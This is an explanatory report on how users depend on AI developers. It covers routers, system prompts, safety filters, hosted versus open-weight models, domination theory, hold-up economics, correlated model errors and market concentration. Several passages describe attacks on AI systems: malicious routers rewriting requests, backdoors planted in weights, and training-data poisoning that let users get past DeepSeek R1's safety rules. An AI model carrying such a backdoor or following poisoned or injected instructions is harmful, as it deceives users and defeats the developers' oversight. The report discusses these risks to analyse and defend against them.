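# Dependence on AI Developers: Loss of User Control and the Risk of Tampering

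## How AI systems reach their users, and who can change them

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar AI systems are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write by calculating one word fragment at a time. The company that trains a model, called its developer, usually also runs it, on its own computers or rented ones. Users don't have a copy of the model. They send text over the internet to the developer's computers, which calculate a reply and send it back. Users therefore don't have to pay for the hardware, but each answer passes through equipment that other people control.

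A large share of the world's population now uses AI this way. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that OpenAI's products reached more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. By early December, ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini had reached 900 million monthly, rather than weekly, users by the middle of the year, according to PPC Land. Three American companies supply the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with Gemini. Strong models are not always widely used. In February 2026, 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT and only 6% had used Claude, according to *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans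 use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a piece of software. The assistant is an agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the actions the model proposes. It sends a request containing the programmer's task, the name of the model to call, a list of the tools the model may use, and some settings. The request goes to an API, the interface through which a customer's software reaches a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers.

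Many requests pass through an intermediary, also called a router or relay. Programmers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs and keep working when one supplier fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Other customers use them because they want a convenient way to pay, or a model that its developer does not offer in their region.

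Web encryption protects the connection from user to router and the connection from router to developer separately. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the request, picks one of its own accounts with a developer, attaches that account's credential, and encrypts everything again for the second connection. In between, the whole exchange is readable text on the router's machine, including any passwords. Whoever runs the router can rewrite the instructions, pass the request to a cheaper model, or edit the answer on its way back, and researchers have found some deliberately malicious routers. Users can't confirm which model answered from the name in the reply, since the router controls that field too.

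Customers can detect some traces of a relay's changes. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments suppliers bill for) than the official API did. Four returned instructions to use a tool although the request had switched tools off; in a second round, 11 to 18 days later, none did. The sample was not random, so the counts are weak evidence about relays in general. A customer who ran the same comparison would find the extra tokens, but could not tell whether the relay had added hidden text or only changed the count.

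The request reaches the developer's API, or a cloud company that sells access to the same model, either through the router or directly. At this stage the developer decides who can use the model, and employers decide for their office workers. 9to5Mac reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it left the model switched off for enterprise customers until their administrators enabled it.

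The model receives the user's message along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator, the company whose product the user has open. The operator may be a bank with a chatbot, the maker of a coding assistant, or the model's developer. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that its models should settle conflicts between instructions by putting OpenAI's own rules first, the operator's instructions second and the user's third. Some safety rules apply whatever operators or users ask for. Anyone who can edit the system prompt, including a single employee, can therefore change what every user of a product reads without retraining the model. Users seldom see the system prompt and see only that the answers have changed.

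Filters also screen the traffic. Anthropic describes its own as smaller AI systems that detect particular kinds of request or output. On the Fable models, they cover offensive hacking, a large part of biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building large AI models. When a filter is triggered, a less capable model can take over. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the replacement for biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for hacking. The filters check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger them even if the user typed nothing unusual. Anthropic made them broad on purpose, and it advises against using Fable for professional biology research for now. Requests can also be refused for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a category for requests that could help develop competing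 AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict.

In Claude's apps, a notice tells the user about the switch, and a label shows which model answered. API customers get a marked refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback, in which case the reply identifies the substitute model. Users depend on the developer to disclose the switch. Without a label, a reply from the weaker model would look like an ordinary reply that happened to be poor. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic made the Fable safeguards visible only in June 2026, after an apology. Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around.

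Customers who request the same model by name can also get different treatment depending on whether they reach it through Anthropic or another company's cloud service, and they would not know without reading the documentation. Anthropic updated its biology filter on its own platforms first, on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services to follow. In *Fallbacks*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tells users of its testing software that the setting for passing refused requests to another model has no effect on those three companies' services.

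A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Microsoft pointed out in February 2026 that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that attackers may tamper with either. Malware scanners already look for malicious code, but altered weights are harder to detect because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading them. The developer can replace the weights with a newly trained version. An insider, or an outsider who gets material into the training data, may also leave a backdoor in them, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Users can check for such changes only by comparing the model's answers.

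Sometimes the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to install a software package. The coding assistant then runs the command on the programmer's machine, with the programmer's permissions, and sends the result back to the model. Third parties write many of these tools. *MalTool* (2026) lists three conditions for a successful attack with a hostile tool: the user installs it, the agent selects it for a task, and its code contains the harmful function. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds software packages, ready-made prompts and downloaded models to the parts that an attacker can alter. The user can at least inspect the commands, since they run locally, but few people read every command before an agent executes it.

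The model's answer returns to the user by the same route as the request. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider uses cryptography to guarantee that the customer receives what the model produced. Xie and colleagues built a router that partly addresses this problem. The part of the router that handles the text runs inside an enclave, a region of a processor that even the owner of the machine cannot read or modify. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program in the enclave, and the user's software checks the fingerprint before it sends anything. This adds about six milliseconds to a request. But an attestation only proves which program is running, and that program could still be harmful. Xie and colleagues also assume that the developer is honest, so their router protects the user from the intermediary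 but does not reduce the user's dependence on the developer.

### Hosted models and models that users run themselves

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so most of the path above no longer applies. The developer can't turn off a user's copy, and can't update it unless the user installs a new version. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which is close enough for much ordinary work.

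The same permanence has drawbacks. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to get around its built-in safeguards. A user who downloads a copy from a stranger also has to trust the stranger. But users who have the model's files can inspect them. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs a model's files, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only through an API. A person who uses an open-weight model on somebody else's computers is still using a hosted model, whatever the licence allows.

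| Who | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can retire, restrict, filter or retrain it. Users see a notice if the developer gives one. | Can stop publishing new versions, but cannot reach existing copies. |
| Developer's employee | Can alter prompts, filters or weights, with or without permission. Users see only different answers. | Can plant a change before release, and not afterwards. |
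| Government | Can order the developer or cloud company to cut users off or change the rules. Users may never learn of the order. | Can forbid distribution or use, but then has to find the copies. |
| Cloud company | Can suspend the service or run it with other settings. Users notice a suspension; settings are harder to see. | Has no hold, unless the user rents its computers. |
| Operator of the product | Chooses the model and writes the system prompt, usually out of the user's sight. | The user does both. |
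| Intermediary | Can read, redirect or rewrite everything. Users see at most an odd bill or a stray tool call. | Has no place in the path. |
| Outside attacker | Has to break into one of the above, poison the training data or plant a hostile tool. Users seldom see it. | Can use poisoned data and hostile tools as well, or offer an altered copy for download. |

### What can go wrong, in the terms of computer security

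Security specialists divide harm to a computer system into three kinds. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies this division to AI.

Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information secret. A relay that stores a customer's conversations breaches it, even if every answer it returns is correct. Wu and colleagues note that testing the answers could not reveal the breach.

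Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authorization. IAPS describes how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Training on this text gave the model a weakness that let users get past its safety rules.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. Vassilev, of the American standards institute NIST, describes an attack on availability as one that disrupts "timely and reliable access" to a model. Availability can also be lost without an attack, as when a translation service stops because the developer has retired the model it runs on.

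IAPS holds that market forces already protect availability, while integrity is neglected. This is plausible for the service as a whole, because a developer loses money whenever its computers are down. It is much less convincing for a single customer whose account the developer has closed, or for an old model that few people still pay for.

Complaints about dependence on AI developers often treat three separate worries as one, though each needs different evidence and remedies. One is that the developer may withdraw the system by retiring a model, closing an account or leaving a country. The user notices at once, and a second supplier or a long notice period would help.

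The developer may instead keep the system running and change it. Security terms fit this case badly. A developer has authority over its own model, so a new filter or a new set of weights does not violate integrity in the strict sense, no matter how much it disrupts a customer's work. IAPS uses a somewhat wider definition that covers "secret or unauthorized modifications", which would include a change that the developer made and concealed. Disclosure, or the right to stay on an old version, would help the user in this case.

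An intermediary, an intruder, a foreign state or an employee acting without permission may also change the system. The developer is then often a victim too, and its good intentions do not prevent tampering if its security is weak.

Real cases do not always fit one of these categories. If a government orders a developer to restrict a model, the developer has full authority to make the change, but the government made the decision. If an employee edits a system prompt, the edit is a product decision if a manager approved it and tampering if not. Users cannot tell which it was because they see only the model's answers.

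## Theory: why dependence may matter even when the developer behaves well

Arguments from political philosophy, economics and computer science suggest that depending on an AI developer is a problem for customers even if the developer does nothing wrong. These arguments would apply, for example, to a developer that gives long notice before it retires a model, announces every change and keeps intruders out.

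### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit revived an old idea of freedom, that a person is free only if nobody could interfere with them at will. Many people would require only that nobody does interfere. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave is still not free, because the master may change his mind. Pettit calls this relationship domination. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced this idea of freedom to the Romans, for whom having a boss was enough to make a person unfree. Philosophers call the view republican, after the Roman Republic.

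The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so the master interferes less and less. If freedom means being left alone, this slave is becoming freer, although he has only become better at pleasing his master. A software company that drops product ideas because an AI developer might object to them is in a similar but milder position.

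*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's (1996) three conditions for domination to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so "with impunity and at will", and can do so in choices the other is in a position to make. Every developer of a hosted model can interfere. The choices at stake depend on the customer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would lose very little from interference, while a law firm that drafts every contract with one model might have to turn away work.

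Whether the developer can act at will is harder to settle. Republican theorists say that a dominating power is arbitrary. Such a power can still be predictable, because a slave who can predict his master is still a slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two accounts of arbitrariness. On the procedural account, a power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it and would still do so if circumstances changed. A retirement policy on a developer's website does badly by this standard because the developer can rewrite it. A promise of a year's notice does better if the customer can enforce it in court, and a law that the developer cannot waive does better still.

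On the democratic account, the people affected must control the power themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. If Bob refuses her a drink tonight, he does so on her instructions. A customer with a contractual right to stay on one version of a model and choose when to move has some of Andrea's control. Users of a free chatbot have almost none, because they learn of a new version only when it appears.

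Pettit's test also excludes much that worries customers. He counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so a power cut at a data centre does not qualify. Retiring an old model to free up computers is a borderline case, because the developer foresees the harm to customers but aims only to save money.

Hamilton's own cases are targeted advertising and social media. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring, for example, opens a private browser window so that advertisements on his other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm. Hamilton argues that users have few ways to hold advertising and social media companies to account, partly because the companies operate across borders and move faster than regulators. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram,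 whose work Hamilton discusses, are more hopeful about automation. They argue that software has no will of its own and doesn't get hungry or proud, so people might suffer less domination under automated rules than under officials. But they add that a bank's customers must be able to challenge its lending algorithm, or the algorithm may transmit the will of its creators. By the same reasoning, the company that controls a hosted model could dominate its users, however impartial the model is.

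Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that non-domination is only an obscure name for being safe from interference. On their view, a customer whom the developer is very unlikely to cut off has nearly all the freedom worth wanting, so good evidence that the developer will not withdraw its service could be enough. Pettit replies that it matters how the customer became safe. Republicans try to limit the master's power or make people less dependent on him, rather than improve his character. Pettit would therefore want customers to ask for an enforceable contract or a usable alternative as well.

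Republicans also have to accept some awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a colony that its empire barely governs with the same colony after independence, when its new government passes many more laws. Republicans consider the independent country freer, despite the extra interference. By the same reasoning, a company that moves from a reliable hosted model to its own computers has gained freedom, even if its service now breaks down every week. Most businesses would consider that a change for the worse. Republicans can agree, because they can value other things besides freedom.

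Gerald Gaus objected that Pettit's theory condemns too much, since any shop that could ruin a rival by cutting prices would seem to dominate it. The political theorist Robert Taylor took up this objection in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) and defended markets on republican grounds. He argued that competition restrains market power, and perfect competition removes it, so republicans should welcome competitive markets for the same reason they welcome the rule of law. If customers can go elsewhere, a developer that mistreats them loses business and so does not act with impunity.

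This is a good reply for customers who have another supplier with a good enough model and can afford to switch. But a customer who doesn't notice that a developer has altered a model has no reason to look for another one, so competition gives little protection against changes that are hard to notice.

Switching developers also doesn't end a customer's need for a developer. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* builds on a claim Alex Gourevitch recovered from nineteenth-century labour republicans: workers may be free to quit any particular employer and still have no reasonable alternative to working for some employer. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is in a similar position. The comparison is weak where an open-weight model would do the job, because the customer can then leave all the developers. It is much stronger for work that only the best two or three models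 can do.

### Why leaving gets harder

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms used for this subject in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change the supplier's conduct, which he called voice. In a later essay of the same title, he recalled that he had considered exit generally costless, except where loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. That description fits someone changing brands of soap, but not a company that has spent a year building a product around one model.

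Exit can also weaken voice. If the large customers with good engineers leave first, the small customers who remain lose the allies whose complaints the developer was most likely to heed.

Other economists have studied what happens when exit is expensive. *The holdup game* (2020) quotes Victor Goldberg's 1976 description of the problem. Before a firm builds a plant on a particular site, it can choose among several suppliers. Afterwards, its supplier is "isolated to some degree from competition" and can "hold up" the firm by demanding better terms, because the firm would lose so much by leaving.

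*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can threaten to leave unless the price comes down. The owner would not have bought the press for less than $5,500 a day but, having already paid for it, is better off accepting anything above $3,500 than losing the customer. The publisher can therefore extract up to $2,000 a day.

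The press owner can do the same to a publisher who has no other press at hand. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers, unlike book publishers, generally own their presses. A newspaper has to come out the next morning, while a book can wait for a printer in another city. By this reasoning, a hospital that needs a model to answer within seconds is more exposed than an archive that can wait a month for document summaries.

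A hypothetical example shows how much power an AI developer can gain over a customer. Two developers offer equally good models for $10,000 a month. A company picks one, then writes instructions for it, learns its typical mistakes, connects it to internal software and trains its staff. Repeating that work for the other model would cost $120,000. If the company expects to use the system for another two years, its developer can charge up to $5,000 a month more than the rival before the company would save money by switching, because $5,000 a month for 24 months comes to $120,000. With only one year of use left, the limit rises to $10,000 a month, since the company would have less time to recover the cost of switching. The developer has this power even though the rival still offers an equally good model at the original price.

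A developer can use this power without raising its price. If it made its filter stricter or switched to a cheaper, weaker model, the company might spend an extra $5,000 a month on staff time and still stay. Klein and colleagues warn that contracts give poor protection when quality is hard to specify. A press owner who wants more money can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs, and the publisher will struggle to disprove this. The quality of a language model's answers is also very hard to specify, and it varies from task to task.

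The risk that a developer will take advantage of its customers harms them even if it never does. Klein and colleagues point out that firms respond to the possibility of hold-up by keeping standby facilities they would not otherwise need and by avoiding investments that would lock them in. A hospital might not build a useful tool because it cannot be sure the model will exist in three years. Patients then go without the tool, even though the developer might have kept the model running for ten years.

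Hold-up has limits. A developer that exploits its current customers will find it harder to attract new ones, and Klein and colleagues regard the fear of losing future business as a major safeguard. A developer that publishes one price for everybody cannot raise it for captive customers alone. Coding agents may also make it easier to move software from one model to another. Economists disagree about how common hold-up is. Later historical research found that the usual account of their most famous example, in which the car-body maker Fisher Body exploited General Motors, is badly inaccurate. The theory helps identify which customers are at risk, but judging the size of that risk requires evidence on the cost of switching.

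### When many firms share one supplier

The discussion so far has considered each customer separately. When many customers depend on the same developer, they can also fail at the same time, and the total harm may be greater than the sum of what each would have suffered alone.

A small calculation shows why dependence may matter even when the developer behaves well. Suppose 100 firms each need a working model, and any supplier fails on a given day with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the harm to society is the square of the number of firms hit that day, so hitting ten firms does 100 times as much harm as hitting one. Squaring is a rough way to represent firms covering for each other. Customers of a pharmacy whose system stops can go to another pharmacy, unless every pharmacy's system has stopped.

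If each firm has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, one firm is hit each day on average (100 × 0.01). The expected value of a square is the variance plus the square of the average. The variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, so the expected harm is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99.

If all 100 firms share one supplier, nothing happens on 99 days in 100. On the remaining day all 100 fail, with a harm of 10,000, so the expected daily harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, even though the average number of firms hit is still one a day. To bring expected harm down to 1.99, the level with separate suppliers, the shared supplier's daily probability of failure would have to be 0.000199, about one-fiftieth that of each separate supplier.

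This factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of firms hit. If harm is proportional to that number, both arrangements have an expected harm of 1, and even a slightly safer shared supplier is the better choice. If harm grows with the number to the power 1.5, the shared supplier has to be about seven times safer to be better.

It also depends on having 100 suppliers that fail independently, which no real market offers. The next table keeps the squared harm and the failure rate of 0.01, and varies the other assumptions. A correlation of 0 means the suppliers fail independently, and 1 means they always fail together.

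| Arrangement for the 100 firms | Expected harm | How much safer one shared supplier must be to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 suppliers, unrelated failures | 1.99 | 50 times |
| 10 suppliers with 10 firms each, unrelated failures | 10.9 | 9 times |
| 100 suppliers, correlation 0.1 | 11.8 | 8.5 times |
| 3 suppliers with a third of the firms each, unrelated failures | 34 | 3 times |
| 100 suppliers, correlation 0.5 | 51 | 2 times |
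| 1 shared supplier | 100 | equally safe |

The row with three suppliers most closely matches the current market for the strongest models. Even a slight correlation of 0.1 means that a hundred suppliers protect society only about as well as ten unrelated ones.

The calculation also assumes that no firm can switch suppliers during a failure. If all the firms shared one main supplier and one equally reliable backup, and the two failed independently, both would be down with probability 0.0001. Expected harm would then be 1, which is lower than with 100 separate suppliers and no backups. However, the backup would have to handle every firm's work at once, and firms would have to know that they needed it, so it would not protect them against tampering that nobody had noticed.

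Several research groups have measured how similar the mistakes of different AI systems are. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems built from shared components will tend to fail the same people. The study divided the rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected by chance. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, both would wrongly reject 1% by chance; if both actually reject 5%, the ratio is five. On three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often than systems that did not. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Shared components are therefore a warning sign, but they do not by themselves show how strongly failures will coincide.

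Different developers' language models also make many of the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce 33% if there were three equally tempting wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate the resemblance, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had little else in common.

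Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the risk that remains after mixing models. Let σ² be the variance of one model's errors, ρ the average correlation between models, and N the number of models. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues asked seven models to trade in 64 invented market situations, and removed the part of each model's behaviour that responded correctly to a gap between price and value. The variance of the remaining behaviour was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for any number of models, so mixing suppliers could remove only about half of it. Stronger models behaved more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were. Seven models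 are a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They then put models into a simulated market. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. In another run, every trader received the same false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Anyone who could tamper with a news feed that many models read might move them all in the same direction, even if different companies had made them.

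These results concern errors of judgement and do not apply to every kind of failure. An employee who edits ChatGPT's system prompt does not change Claude. If one developer goes bankrupt or closes a customer's account, its rivals' models remain available. But developers that rent computers from the same cloud company may have outages at the same time, and a single government order or poisoned public website could affect several developers. Buying from two developers therefore gives more protection against one company's decisions than against mistakes that all models tend to make.

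Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second may have to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, it would get an independent opinion and might find someone the algorithm had underrated.

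The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must on average be better than the second name. And the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor chooses less accurately. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their recruiters, because each firm considers its own gain and ignores the loss of variety. So even if every customer prefers the same developer, the customers as a group may not be better off.

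Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human recruiters also make similar mistakes to one another, so independent judgement is scarcer than the models assume. Firms that gain from independent information will also seek it out. In one class of hiring models, this keeps total welfare at half the achievable maximum or more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. A single algorithm can also combine many opinions. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, one shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better people than the firms did separately.

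Their defence works well for hiring, partly because the number of jobs is fixed. If a shared algorithm rejects one applicant, another gets the job, and the same number of people end up without work. The number of people harmed by an outage isn't fixed in this way, because all the users of a shared model can lose it at once without anyone else gaining.

### The case for central custody

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults are easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all outcomes than when many interact to produce them. This point matters more for security than their previous one, and the same reasoning supports leaving models in the hands of a few capable developers.

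If researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used model, a developer that hosts the model can replace the weights overnight for every customer, including those who never heard of the problem. But if 100 firms keep their own copies, each has to learn of the fault, obtain new weights, test them and install them. Some will take months, and a few will never install the fix.

A host can also stop misuse. It can compare requests across accounts, notice someone working towards a weapon in small steps, and cut that person off. Someone with a private copy faces no such check. The developer's power over its users therefore often protects people who are not customers. If a model proves dangerous in a way that testing missed, its host can withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall thousands of downloaded copies.

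Security can also be cheaper per customer when one developer provides it, because much of the work costs about the same whether it protects one customer or a thousand. A hundred firms that each spend $200,000 a year on security might each employ one specialist who works office hours. A developer with the same $20 million could employ a large team, monitor its systems day and night, and study attacks that no single firm would see often enough to recognise.

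A successful attack on the developer is worth far more to an attacker than one on a single customer. A state that would not bother with a single law office might spend years trying to get into a company that serves half the legal profession. One disloyal employee at the developer could also affect all its customers. As a developer grows, its defences improve but it also attracts stronger attackers, and there is no general rule for which increases faster.

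A developer could conceivably be much safer from ordinary breakdowns than a small firm running its own server. A failure rate of 1% means about three and a half days of downtime a year, and a rate 50 times lower means about an hour and three quarters. A skilled operator might achieve the lower rate where a small firm could not. If harm is proportional to how long a failure lasts, a developer that recovers ten times faster needs to fail only five times less often to reduce harm by the same factor of 50. The risk of rare, deliberate attacks is much harder to judge. A developer with a 1% annual risk of serious compromise would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean decade would be weak evidence of whether the annual risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000.

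Central custody also raises Pettit's objection again, because a developer that can repair everyone's model overnight can make other changes just as quickly. Republican theory does not require abolishing that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated wide discretion. This does not reduce citizens' freedom as long as the bank's use of that discretion is held accountable to publicly understood goals. Likewise, a developer could keep the weights under outside rules on notice, inspection and appeals. Urgent security patches would need an exemption from the notice period, which would give the developer back some of the discretion the rules had removed.

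Whether central custody is better than many separate suppliers depends largely on how harm grows with the number of users affected. For a tool that drafts advertisements, harm probably grows roughly in proportion to that number, so a central developer would be the better choice even if it were only slightly safer. For pharmacies or payments, harm may grow much faster. Incident records could show how often different developers fail together if outages, wrong answers and tampering were counted separately. The records would also need to cover intrusions both at large developers and at firms that run their own models, so that the two could be compared, and include the number of users each intrusion affected.

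The case against dependence would be weaker if most customers would notice a change that gave them reason to leave and could move within days. If people could already do the same damage with models that anyone can download, a host's safeguards would prevent little, which would weaken the case for central control.

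## How dependent users are: market figures and surveys

Official bodies have published figures on the number and size of AI suppliers, although these are better for chips and cloud computing than for models. There are few records of what it costs customers to change supplier. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of executives, and the two largest in 2026 came from companies that sell related products.

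### How to measure concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. For four suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in this example. Under the American merger guidelines issued in 2023, any market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

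The result depends heavily on what you count. Suppose a market has three developers. A runs a popular chatbot that most people use for free, B sells an expensive model to businesses, and C sells a cheap model that other companies' software calls millions of times a day.

| | Share of users | Share of requests | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Developer B | 9% | 20% | 60% |
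| Developer C | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| HHI | 8,182 | 3,800 | 4,600 |

Each developer leads on one measure. The number of users is the right measure of the risk that an employee could change what the public reads by editing one system prompt. The number of requests is a better guide to how much work would stop in an outage, and revenue is a better guide to who can set prices. User totals count a person with two chatbots twice, and a single request may contain one question or a whole software project. All three measures mostly miss open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Pew's figures on how many Americans have used ChatGPT and Claude count people, so they cannot show how much business software relies on either.

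The index also describes the market as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much any one customer depends on a developer. A company that has built everything on Developer C's model depends on C completely, even though C earns only a tenth of the revenue.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

Chips are the most concentrated part of the supply chain. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used for AI at over 80%. That share alone makes the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, at least 6,400. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips, and every maker of AI chips uses printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Jackson and Hogg caution that they did not define these markets as a competition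 authority would, so the shares may leave out products that buyers would accept as substitutes. For example, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but offer them mainly through their own clouds.

Trouble in the chip market would affect users slowly, because chips that a developer has already installed keep working if Nvidia stops selling. The effects would be higher prices, tighter usage limits and fewer new developers. A cloud company can affect users much more directly, since it can suspend the computers that a model runs on.

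Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts their combined share of infrastructure-as-a-service, the rental of raw computing power, at nearly 75%. Gambacorta and Shreeti are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The underlying figure is about 74%, from 2023. Even if the three companies had equal shares, that figure would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,825.

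Lehmacher's *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?* quotes BIS figures that give Amazon 31% of the overall cloud computing market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,658. If no other company is larger than Google, the remaining 34% adds at most about 360, so the index is between roughly 1,660 and 2,020. A market split equally among five or six suppliers would have a similar index, so cloud computing is far less concentrated than chips.

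The cloud companies also have a stake in the developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC, and each cloud company also builds its own models. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They said the partnerships could make it more expensive for the developers to change cloud supplier, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). Some developers have since spread their work across suppliers, and Jackson and Hogg mention a $300 billion contract between OpenAI and Oracle.

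These ties can leave a customer dependent on one company even if it buys from two developers as a precaution. For example, if the customer uses both Claude and Gemini through Google's cloud, Google can suspend its access to both.

Gambacorta and Shreeti fear that market concentration will reinforce itself. A company with its own cloud can train better models, which attract more users, whose data help it improve its models further. They add that the strength of this loop depends on how much each extra piece of data improves a model, which is still unsettled. They also concede that training may become cheap enough for newcomers to compete, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

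Figures are poor for the models themselves, which matter most to users. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, says market shares are difficult to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) gives ChatGPT over 60% of generative AI subscriptions. The report was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. Its figure comes from a blog post, and subscriptions leave out both free users and companies that pay by the request. If the figure is right, the concentration index for subscriptions is at least 3,600. The report also observes that thousands of companies use AI models from a very small number of providers.

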